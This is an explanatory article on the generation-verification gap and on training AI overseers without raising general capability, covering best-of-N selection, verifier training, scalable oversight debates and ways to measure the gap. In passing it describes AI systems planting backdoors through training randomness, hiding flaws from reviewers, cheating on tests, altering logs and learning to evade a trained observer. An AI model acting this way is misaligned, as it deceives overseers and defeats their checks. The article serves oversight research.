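# The generation-verification gap and whether oversight can be trained without raising general capability

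## Background: producing answers, checking them, and training overseers

A language model can produce an answer to a problem, which researchers call generation, or judge whether a given answer is correct, which they call verification. Many researchers expect models to be better at verification than at generation. The generation-verification gap (GV-gap) is the size of that advantage, usually expressed as the accuracy a model gains when a verifier filters its answers. The gap matters to AI safety because developers already use models to check the work of other models, and want those checkers to stay reliable when the work is too hard for a person to check alone. They would also like to train such checkers without making models better at solving problems, but whether they can is unsettled.

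### One arithmetic problem, two tasks

Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school. After school he walks back to the house and then on to the market. He walks 140 metres in total. How far is the market from the house?

The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, shows two attempted solutions. The correct one doubles the 50 metres to cover the walk to school and back, then subtracts 100 from 140 to get 40. The other leaves out the walk home, so it subtracts 50 from 140 and gets 90.

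In the generation task the model sees only the question. It writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these steps, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

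where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model therefore holds a distribution over answers, not a single answer. It might put 30% of its probability on solutions that end in 40, 20% on solutions that end in 90, and scatter the rest. Sampling means drawing one answer from this distribution, and a second draw may well differ from the first. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread.

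In the verification task, the model sees the question and one proposed solution, and must judge whether the solution is correct. It can substitute the proposed number into the problem and check the total. For example, 50 + 50 + 40 gives the required 140, while 50 + 50 + 90 gives 190. It can also solve the problem from scratch and compare the results, but then checking the answer takes at least as much skill as finding it.

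A verifier is any model, or any way of using one, that scores answers or accepts and rejects them. In self-verification a model checks its own answers, and in cross-verification it checks another model's. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) also distinguishes verifiers by what they output and what they examine. A discriminative verifier returns a number, such as a 0.9 probability that the solution ending in 40 is correct, while a generative verifier writes its judgement in words. Some verifiers examine only the final answer, and others score every step, so they could flag the subtraction "140 − 50" itself. A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, such as "this counts the walk to school but not the walk home." It helps a person far more than just "incorrect", but it also comes close to giving away the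 solution, which matters if the checker is not supposed to make other models better at solving problems.

### Drawing many answers and choosing one

The simplest measure of generation is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. If that chance is *p* for a given problem, the chance that at least one of *k* independent samples is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.3 for Andy's walk, at least one of ten samples is correct about 97% of the time. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by drawing *n* samples per problem (*n* ≥ *k*), counting the *c* correct ones, and averaging 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) across problems, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Putting an estimated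 *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* instead gives a biased result.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, even if nobody could pick it out. Best-of-N, the realistic version, samples N answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. *V-STaR* gives an example in which a verifier has ranked ten solutions to a problem, and the five correct ones rank 1st, 3rd, 4th, 6th and 8th. There are 210 ways to draw four of the ten, and the verifier picks a correct solution in 143 of them, or 68%, compared with 50% for a single random draw. Only five of the 210 draws contain no correct solution, so pass@4 is 98%. A perfect verifier would match that, which means better verification could add up to 30 points without changing the answers.

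Real systems show differences of this size. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one sample per problem, and at least one of 100 samples worked for 77.5%. When the researchers picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. That selection method gained only roughly 7 of the 40 points available from drawing 100 samples, and gaining the other 33 would require a better way to recognise a working program.

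More samples do not always help. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one, and every extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to get a freakishly high score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out what happens when both kinds of score follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

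$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With means one point apart and standard deviations 0.4 apart, that is about 23 samples. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in practice, though much later: their smaller verifier kept improving results up to 400 samples per problem, after which accuracy began to drop.

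### Training a generator and training a verifier

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on worked solutions to the training problems, then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final number was right, even if the reasoning was bad. They then fine-tuned a separate model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution is right. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. With enough training data, this improved on fine-tuning the generator alone by about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have.

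Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks answers with a fixed program instead of a learned verifier. In the procedure described in *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, the model samples answers, and each one gets a set reward if the program verifies that it is correct and nothing otherwise. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. For Andy's walk, the program only has to compare the final number with 40. RLVR is meant to improve generation, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it also encourages models to backtrack and verify their own work while they reason, so training a model to produce answers can also train it to check them.

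Researchers disagree about what RLVR adds. Some find that it makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries, and others find that it teaches new strategies. Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to problem difficulty. In their experiments, training on a mix of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easier ones. Training on hard problems did more to expand what the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget easier ones. Pass@1 and pass@k can therefore move in opposite directions, so anyone who claims that a training run left a model "no more capable" needs to specify which of the two did not change.

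### Why people want models as overseers

A person can check Andy's walk in seconds. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a harder case, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, and nobody can easily tell whether the models are acting as intended. Supervising such systems is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper also gave an early reason for optimism, because people who worked through hard questions in conversation with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

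An overseer is a model that people use to help them check or understand another model's outputs or workings. Some overseers are verifiers in the narrow sense and judge whether an answer is right. Others check conduct, such as whether a coding model ran the tests it reported running. A good overseer does not guarantee good oversight, since a company may decide that using it costs too much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, which is a different quantity from the GV-gap.

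The underlying worry is that checking may improve only when general ability improves. If so, the best overseer available at any time would be only about as capable as the best system that needs overseeing. Safety research would also advance general capability, because every better overseer would be a better problem-solver or would help someone build one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rates each player with an Elo score, as in chess. A player's score in the game rises linearly with its general capability, except when the player is too weak to compete or so strong that extra capability no longer helps. When the opponent was 400 points stronger in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, and about 10% in two others, one of which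 involved finding backdoors in code. The rates fell further against still stronger opponents. Training aimed only at oversight might raise scores at every level of general capability, but the framework can't estimate by how much because general capability is its only input.

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the research organisation Transluce, argued in 2026 that the field should try to "at least partially decouple oversight from capabilities". On this argument, an off-the-shelf assistant becomes superhuman at oversight only once general systems are superhuman, which is too late. Steinhardt proposes using specialised data, because AI abilities have grown fastest where training data is plentiful and oversight can supply its own. For example, it is hard to find a situation in which a coding assistant slips malware into a user's program, but comparatively easy to confirm one once found. If the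 approach works, groups without a frontier model could still do frontier oversight. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan to train a model on the results of a great many experiments on the system it will oversee, then apply RLVR on oversight tasks, and finally teach it to answer people's questions. By September 2026 the group had trained oversight assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, as Steinhardt reported in the talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026). Models of that size are already capable, so the practical question is how much the oversight training adds to the general ability they already have.

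### Neutral in the weights, neutral in use

"Without raising general capability" can mean two things. Training is neutral in the weights if the trained model, answering alone, is no better at generating answers than before. One can test this by having the model solve Andy's walk and similar problems before and after training and comparing the scores. Training is neutral in use if no generator becomes materially better when the trained verifier selects its answers or supplies its training signal. Testing this requires pairing the verifier with generators, including ones the verifier's developers did not build.

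Training a verifier can improve a system's answers even when the generator's weights don't change. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier in separate networks and held the generator fixed while the verifier learned. Using the verifier to select answers still improved results as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. A verifier that could only score solutions would show no problem-solving ability of its own when tested, yet it would still have this effect. Best-of-N selection can never beat the same generator's pass@N, the rate at which at least one of N samples is correct. Using the verifier as a reward to train the generator changes the generator's distribution, so that limit can move.

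The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model learns to check arithmetic by solving each problem itself and comparing results. This makes it a better generator, so the training was not neutral in the weights. But if a program already compares every answer with the correct number, no generator gains anything from the model's verdicts.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports training a model for oversight while preserving its capabilities as an assistant. The researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to play a new role, the "observer", which answers questions about what the same model does in its usual role as an assistant. Between these training steps, they ran others that pulled the assistant's outputs back towards those of the original model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the observer averaged 0.907 at detecting behaviour such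 as flattery and cheating on tests, against 0.828 for a separate, more capable model that read the same transcripts. The assistant's responses did shift somewhat, even though its capabilities were preserved. The result also leaves open what effect the observer's reports would have if they were used as a reward. The researchers advise against that use because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

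The two properties also call for different precautions. Neutrality in the weights is a property of the trained model, so its developer can check it before release. Neutrality in use depends on who can query the verifier, how often, and which generators they have. A company can limit these things by keeping a strong verifier in-house, but not after it publishes the weights.

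## Deciding whether verification is easier for a given task

Training an overseer to exploit the GV-gap only makes sense on tasks that have one. People who expect a gap usually argue from complexity theory, from statistics, or from the everyday experience of judging things they could not make. Each argument holds for only some tasks.

### What complexity theory implies

A Sudoku is a partly filled 9 × 9 grid that the solver has to complete so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. As Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, solving one takes a long time because there are many candidates to try. A finished grid needs only 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, plus a comparison with the original clues.

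Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, extends this to grids of any size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Can this grid be completed?" is in NP because a completed grid is such a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking algorithm can solve the problem without using the proof. Most researchers suspect that some problems in NP are not in P, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). If they are right, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no algorithm can always find quickly.

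P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a formal proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about polynomials and arithmetic, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkaz 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A month earlier, the two companies had announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, which AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes as the basis of hundreds of studies. The hypothesis set a minimum time for any algorithm that solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. OpenAI published an algorithm with a computer-checked proof that it beats this minimum, though it still takes longer than polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Checking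 a proposed set of values takes as long as before, so the gap between solving and checking 3-SAT is smaller than most researchers had assumed.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about language models. It would concern the hardest inputs of each size, as the size grows without limit, and a problem that is hard on those inputs can be easy on nearly every input that comes up in practice. It would also compare the best possible algorithms, and a network may not have learned the best algorithm for solving or for checking. A ten-line program never misses a repeated 7 in a Sudoku, but a network that judges grids by how plausible they look might miss one. Whether a given model checks Sudokus better than it solves them therefore has to be tested.

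Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, give a version of the argument that applies directly to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They treat reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. Each node is an intermediate conclusion, each edge is a valid inference, and a solution is a path from the premises to the answer. In Andy's walk, one node might be "the trip to school and back is 100 metres" and the next "the market is 40 metres from the house". A proposed path *v*₀, …, *v*ₖ is valid if

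$$v_0 = s, \quad v_k = t, \quad \text{and} \quad (v_i, v_{i+1}) \in E \ \text{ for every } i < k$$

where *s* is the start, *t* is the target and *E* is the set of edges. None of these checks depends on the result of another, so a network can do them all at once. That puts verification in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do the same computations.

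Finding a path seems to need more layers as the graph grows, because the nodes reachable at each step depend on those reached at the step before. Deciding whether a path exists is NL-complete in an ordinary graph, and P-hard if some conclusions need several premises at once. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve all such problems. If so, a fixed-depth transformer can check a path in one pass but can't always find one in one pass.

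Nobody has proved those separations between classes, and the model of reasoning also makes verification look easier than it can be in practice. It assumes that the checker already knows which inferences are valid, either because the prompt lists them or because the network memorised them in training. In a research-level proof, working out whether one line follows from the last may be most of the work of checking. The model also limits the generator to one pass, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for every token and can read what it has already written. The experiments in the same paper don't test the theorem, because their verifiers score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and never check its steps individually.

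### Choosing a label instead of writing an answer

The statistical argument is that a model only has to choose between two labels to verify an answer, but has to find a good one among all the token sequences it could write to generate it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, connect this to a standard idea in statistical learning theory, that learning the boundary between two categories is generally easier than learning the full joint distribution of inputs and outputs. They add that errors compound when a model writes one token at a time. For example, if it picks an acceptable token 99% of the time and can never recover from a bad one, a 100-token answer is right only about 37% of the time.

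Part of this advantage is an illusion, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. If only 10% of proposed answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common label. The difficulty of verification also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. It is easier to reject "The capital of France is Banana" than "The capital of France is London", and an overseer mostly sees plausible errors like the second because it checks the answers of a capable model.

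A one-word verdict can also take a lot of work to reach. Checking whether a 200-page proof is correct, for example, may take months. So the statistical argument is more convincing when the model can judge an answer from what it has already learned, as with the capital of France, than when it has to work the verdict out.

### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Davidson and colleagues divide GV-gaps into three classes. A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition, as when a person can't remember a name but can pick it from a list. A computational gap exists when a solution takes more computation to find than to check, as in Sudoku. They say generation is provably harder for many such problems, though for Sudoku on large grids this depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great prose but can't write it. Language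 models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's output to their own but can't match it.

The classes differ in the evidence available to a verifier. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku from the grid alone, but to check the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" it needs to know the fact already or look it up. Researchers can measure both kinds of gap against a right answer, but only factual gaps are easy to trace to particular training data. In *The Future of Facts*, for instance, models learned to recognise invented facts before they could produce them. Aesthetic judgements have no agreed right answer, so a "gap" there can only mean that the model agrees with some set of judges.

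A single oversight task can involve all three. To review a coding model's report on its own work, an overseer may have to look up whether the tests ran, work out whether the code is correct, and judge whether the design is good. An advantage at one is weak evidence of an advantage at the others.

### Leike's case for relying on the difference

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used the principle that evaluation is easier than generation in a plan for aligning AI systems with people's intentions. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he proposes that AI systems produce most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it, with help from AI. As long as evaluation stays easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI generator, so the method can be extended to harder tasks.

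Leike draws on examples from many areas to argue that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes. Where buyers can't evaluate a product, as with nutritional supplements that only a laboratory can test, poor products flood the market. Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others.

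The most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which could have blind spots. Leike concludes only that verification is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

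Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to write one's own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is genuine, and easier to encrypt a dog picture than to tell whether some data is an encrypted dog picture. Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for oversight. For example, an AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. Code that might be malicious is also unsafe to run, and without running it, finding a hidden flaw could take longer than rewriting the program.

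By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment overall. But *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", such as those that require research taste, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025. Leike adds that researchers could still read and understand what models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work in the same way once they couldn't.

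### Wentworth's counterexample and the replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that verification is generally easier than generation. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show that verification is easier only among problems selected for easy verification. Outside NP, verification can be harder than generation. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

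Several commenters objected that this compares unlike tasks, because the generator can pick an easy program while the verifier has to judge any program it is given. One compared it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can build a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments. A customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one, and an overseer can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter proposed having the generator supply a proof with the program, and rejecting both if the proof is too hard to check.

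Another example from the comments shows how much such supporting evidence can help. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of exactly two primes is hard, since it generally means factoring the number. A person may need a while to decide whether 8,633 is such a product, but if they are also given the factors 89 and 97, they only need to multiply them and quickly check that both are prime. How hard an answer is to verify therefore depends partly on what the overseer requires the generator to provide.

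Wentworth replied that sending back borderline cases works badly against an adversary, which would look for flawed work that doesn't seem borderline. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The commenter with the sand pile answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under the same threat either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

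*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about whether delegation works in general. Wentworth argues that most goods in an ordinary house have flaws that the buyer didn't notice but would have paid to avoid. A shopper can't write down a test for "the best fridge for me", because people don't understand their own long-term values well enough. Someone who outsources part of an app may find that stating exactly what the code should do takes as much work as writing it.

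One reply separates the claim that verification is easy from the claim that it is easier than generation. A fridge may have faults that its owner never notices, but this counts against the second claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than finding the faults. This is a fair defence of the principle, but an overseer can be better at checking work than at producing it and still not check well enough to be relied on, especially when the work comes from a stronger model. Wentworth argues that a single property can block delegation if it is both essential to safety and hard to verify, and gives strategic deception as an example.

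### Finding one flaw and certifying that there are none

Much of this dispute comes from treating two kinds of claim as one. "This program has a security hole" and "this program has no security holes" both call for verification, but they have different logical forms. If *B*(*x*) means that the program misbehaves on input *x*, the claims are

$$\exists x \; B(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x \; \neg B(x)$$

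One bad input proves the first. The second covers every input, so a million harmless ones don't prove it.

A critic can turn a search for flaws into a series of claims about specific flaws, which are easier to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that it is much easier to evaluate a bug that another model has identified than to find it in a large body of code. One commenter looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth was not convinced, because people would mostly fail to notice the attacks that are hard to recognise, even if there were many.

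Simple arithmetic shows why both sides can seem right. Suppose a carelessly written program has ten flaws, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The reviewer will almost certainly catch at least one, which is enough to reject the program, but will catch all ten only about 35% of the time. Now suppose a saboteur has hidden a single flaw in a program so well that the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. That program will pass review 95% of the time.

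Another of Wentworth's commenters observed that the problem remains even if you fix each flaw a critic reports and then ask for another. When the reports stop, the program may have no flaws left, or the critic may be unable to find the ones that remain. The same asymmetry affects a verifier's training data. An "incorrect" label is reliable when someone has demonstrated a flaw, but a "correct" label may only mean that nobody has found one yet.

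### How the form of an answer changes the cost of checking it

Recent results in mathematics show that even when an answer is definitely right or wrong, its form affects how easy it is to check. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that a function made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant of its derivatives is a non-zero constant. It had been open since 1939 when an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's model Fable 5, refuted it in July 2026. Hindustan Times reports in *We taught machines to generate answers* that the counterexample was 216 characters long and that a person could check it by hand within a day. One way to check it is to compute the determinant and then show that two different inputs produce the same output.

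In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its output was about 125 pages long. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper to make it understandable.

Both results were disproofs, so the difference between proving and refuting a claim does not explain why one was easier to check than the other. The Jacobian counterexample is a single object that anyone who knows enough algebra can check. Erdős's conjecture was about how fast the number of pairs grows as points are added, so no single arrangement could refute it. The model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that the number of pairs in them grows faster than conjectured.

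A computer can do much of the checking if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, the most prominent example, which makes every step explicit enough for a program to verify. This shifts work from the person checking the proof to the person writing it, though *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) uses case studies to argue that the extra work is often manageable. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the computer checked the part they care about.

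Those checks take work. OpenAI released its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as both Lean code and a 166-page paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the paper's. In the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but the bound is still enough for the disproof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released at once in October 2026 had a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

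A formal check may also leave out something important. Two researchers who read OpenAI's long paper on matrix multiplication found a major result about circuit size among its intermediate steps. OpenAI had not announced it, and the accompanying Lean proof did not fully cover it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was right but had learned very little from it. An overseer that returns only "correct" would leave people in the same position.

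### Questions to ask of a task

Before choosing a task for training an overseer, a developer can ask four questions about it. Is there a ground truth, so that a verdict can be right or wrong? Is the answer short? Can a computer run it or formally check it? Are the likely errors hidden, either by accident or on purpose? The answers can differ sharply between tasks that all look like "checking a coding model":

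| Task for the overseer | Ground truth? | Short answer? | Can a computer check it? | Hidden errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the model ran the tests it reported | Yes, in the logs | Yes | Yes | Only if the model can alter the logs |
| Confirm a backdoor that a critic has reported | Yes | Yes, an input that triggers it | Yes, in an isolated environment | No, the critic has located the flaw |
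| Certify that a large program has no backdoor | Yes, but often unknown | No | Only against a written specification | Yes, if the author is an adversary |
| Judge whether a research plan is promising | Perhaps years later | Often | No | Often |

The first task has the most favourable answers but the least need for a trained overseer, since an ordinary program can search the logs. The third and fourth tasks need better overseers, but reliable labels for training them are hard to get. Searching for backdoors and confirming each candidate falls between these extremes. As in Steinhardt's malware example, a backdoor is hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm. The search can't show that a program has no backdoors, so a developer who trains an overseer on confirmed backdoors has to test separately how many it misses.

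## Choosing a measure of the gap and calculating it

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several quantities, so after choosing a task, a developer has to decide which one to measure. A better verifier widens some of them and narrows others. To illustrate, suppose a generator answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

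### Accuracy gained by filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the accuracy a generator gains when a verifier filters its answers. Call the generator *f* and the verifier *g*. The utility *u*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if answer *y* to problem *x* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *J*(*f*) is the generator's average utility, which here is its accuracy. The verifier gives each answer a score, *û*<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *y*), and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, answers that pass a threshold get a weight of 1 and all others get 0. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these weights, then rescaling them to add up to 1 for each problem, gives the filtered distribution *f*[*w*(*û*<sub>g</sub>)]. The GV-gap is

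$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Of 100 answers to the example problem, 40 are right, and the verifier accepts 32 of those. It also accepts 18 of the 60 wrong answers. Filtered accuracy is therefore 32/50, or 64%, and the gap is 24 points.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement there and averages the results:

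$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i - p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of problems, *p*<sub>i</sub> is the generator's accuracy on problem *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the filtered accuracy on that problem. In the example, filtering raises accuracy by 24 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 0.40.

If the generator is still right 40% of the time but a new verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it accepts 36 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of 100. This raises filtered accuracy to about 86%, the gap to about 46 points and the relative gap to 0.76.

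The relative gap depends on whether the division comes before or after averaging over problems. One 7-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues tested was 53.2% accurate on GSM8K, with a gap of 4.1 points. Dividing 4.1 by the remaining 46.8 gives 0.09, but the relative gap was 0.14 because it is calculated for each problem and then averaged, which gives small gains on nearly solved problems a lot of weight. The ratio is 0/0 on a problem the generator always solves, so anyone who reports a relative gap needs a rule for such problems.

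Neither calculation involves training. One could instead fine-tune the generator on the filtered answers and report how much it improves, but this mixes the verifier's contribution with other effects. In the same study, two models improved by more than their gap after one round of fine-tuning because they had also learned to use the benchmark's required answer format.

### Accuracy lost in selection

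Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, give the same name to a different quantity:

$$\text{pass@}K - \text{success rate of the verifier's choice}$$

This gap is the accuracy lost when a verifier picks worse than a perfect one would from the same *K* answers, so "selection shortfall" is a clearer name for it. The Weaver method combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. In its evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 answers per question. On average across four benchmarks, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of the 100 was right 91.9% of the time. Choosing the most common answer gave 72.2% accuracy, and Weaver reached 87.7%.

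Compared with the majority vote, Weaver narrowed the selection shortfall from 19.7 points to 4.2. It also widened the best-of-N version of the GV-gap, which is the accuracy gained by selection, from 3.8 points to 19.3. The two quantities always add up to the difference between pass@1 and pass@100, here 23.5 points, so with the generator and the number of samples fixed, a better verifier raises the gain by exactly as much as it reduces the shortfall.

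The shortfall depends heavily on the number of samples. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws *N* answers to a problem and submits one of the accepted ones at random:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

Here *a* is the chance that a sampled answer is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted. The first factor is the filtered accuracy, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. In the example, *a* is 0.32 and *s* is 0.50. Ten samples give a success rate of 63.9% against a pass@10 of 99.4%, a shortfall of 35.5 points. The better verifier cuts the shortfall to 14.1 points. With only one sample, the first verifier's success rate is 32%, which is worse than using no verifier, because a rejected answer is never submitted and so counts as a failure in the formula.

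### Verification accuracy minus generation accuracy

A third approach is to compare how often a model is right in each task. Davidson and colleagues score generation by the probability of the correct answer and verification by

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong})$$

where α is the share of candidate answers that are wrong. If half are wrong, the example verifier scores 75%, which is 35 points above the generator's 40%. If it checks the generator's own answers, 60% of which are wrong, it scores 74%, and the difference is 34 points.

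That difference can be large even for a useless verifier. One that rejected everything would judge 60% of the generator's answers correctly, 20 points above the generator's own accuracy. Davidson and colleagues' correction for trivial guessing, which subtracts max(α, 1 − α), gives the useless verifier zero and the example verifier 14 points. But a perfect verifier would get only 40, so corrected verification and generation accuracy are on different scales, and it is better to report them side by side than to subtract one from the other.

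In an earlier comparison, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) used answer quality instead of raw verification accuracy. It scored a generator by the average quality of one answer, and a discriminator (a verifier) by the quality of the answer it preferred out of two. It scored critiques in the same way, choosing between two answers by the severity of the flaw that the model's critique identified, with people or a program checking that the critique was valid. The difference between the discriminator and critique scores matters especially for oversight, because it shows how far a model can tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain the flaw to a person.

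On the example problem, choosing between two answers gives a smaller gain than filtering does. Both answers are right 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the verifier breaks ties at random, it picks the right answer in 75% of those mixed pairs. Accuracy is therefore 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 52%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 24 from filtering. Even a perfect verifier could gain only 24 points by choosing between two answers.

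The paper gives two reasons for measuring verifiers this way. A discriminator doesn't have to be calibrated to how often each generator is right. It also has to distinguish between answers to the same question, so it gets no credit for recognising which questions are hard.

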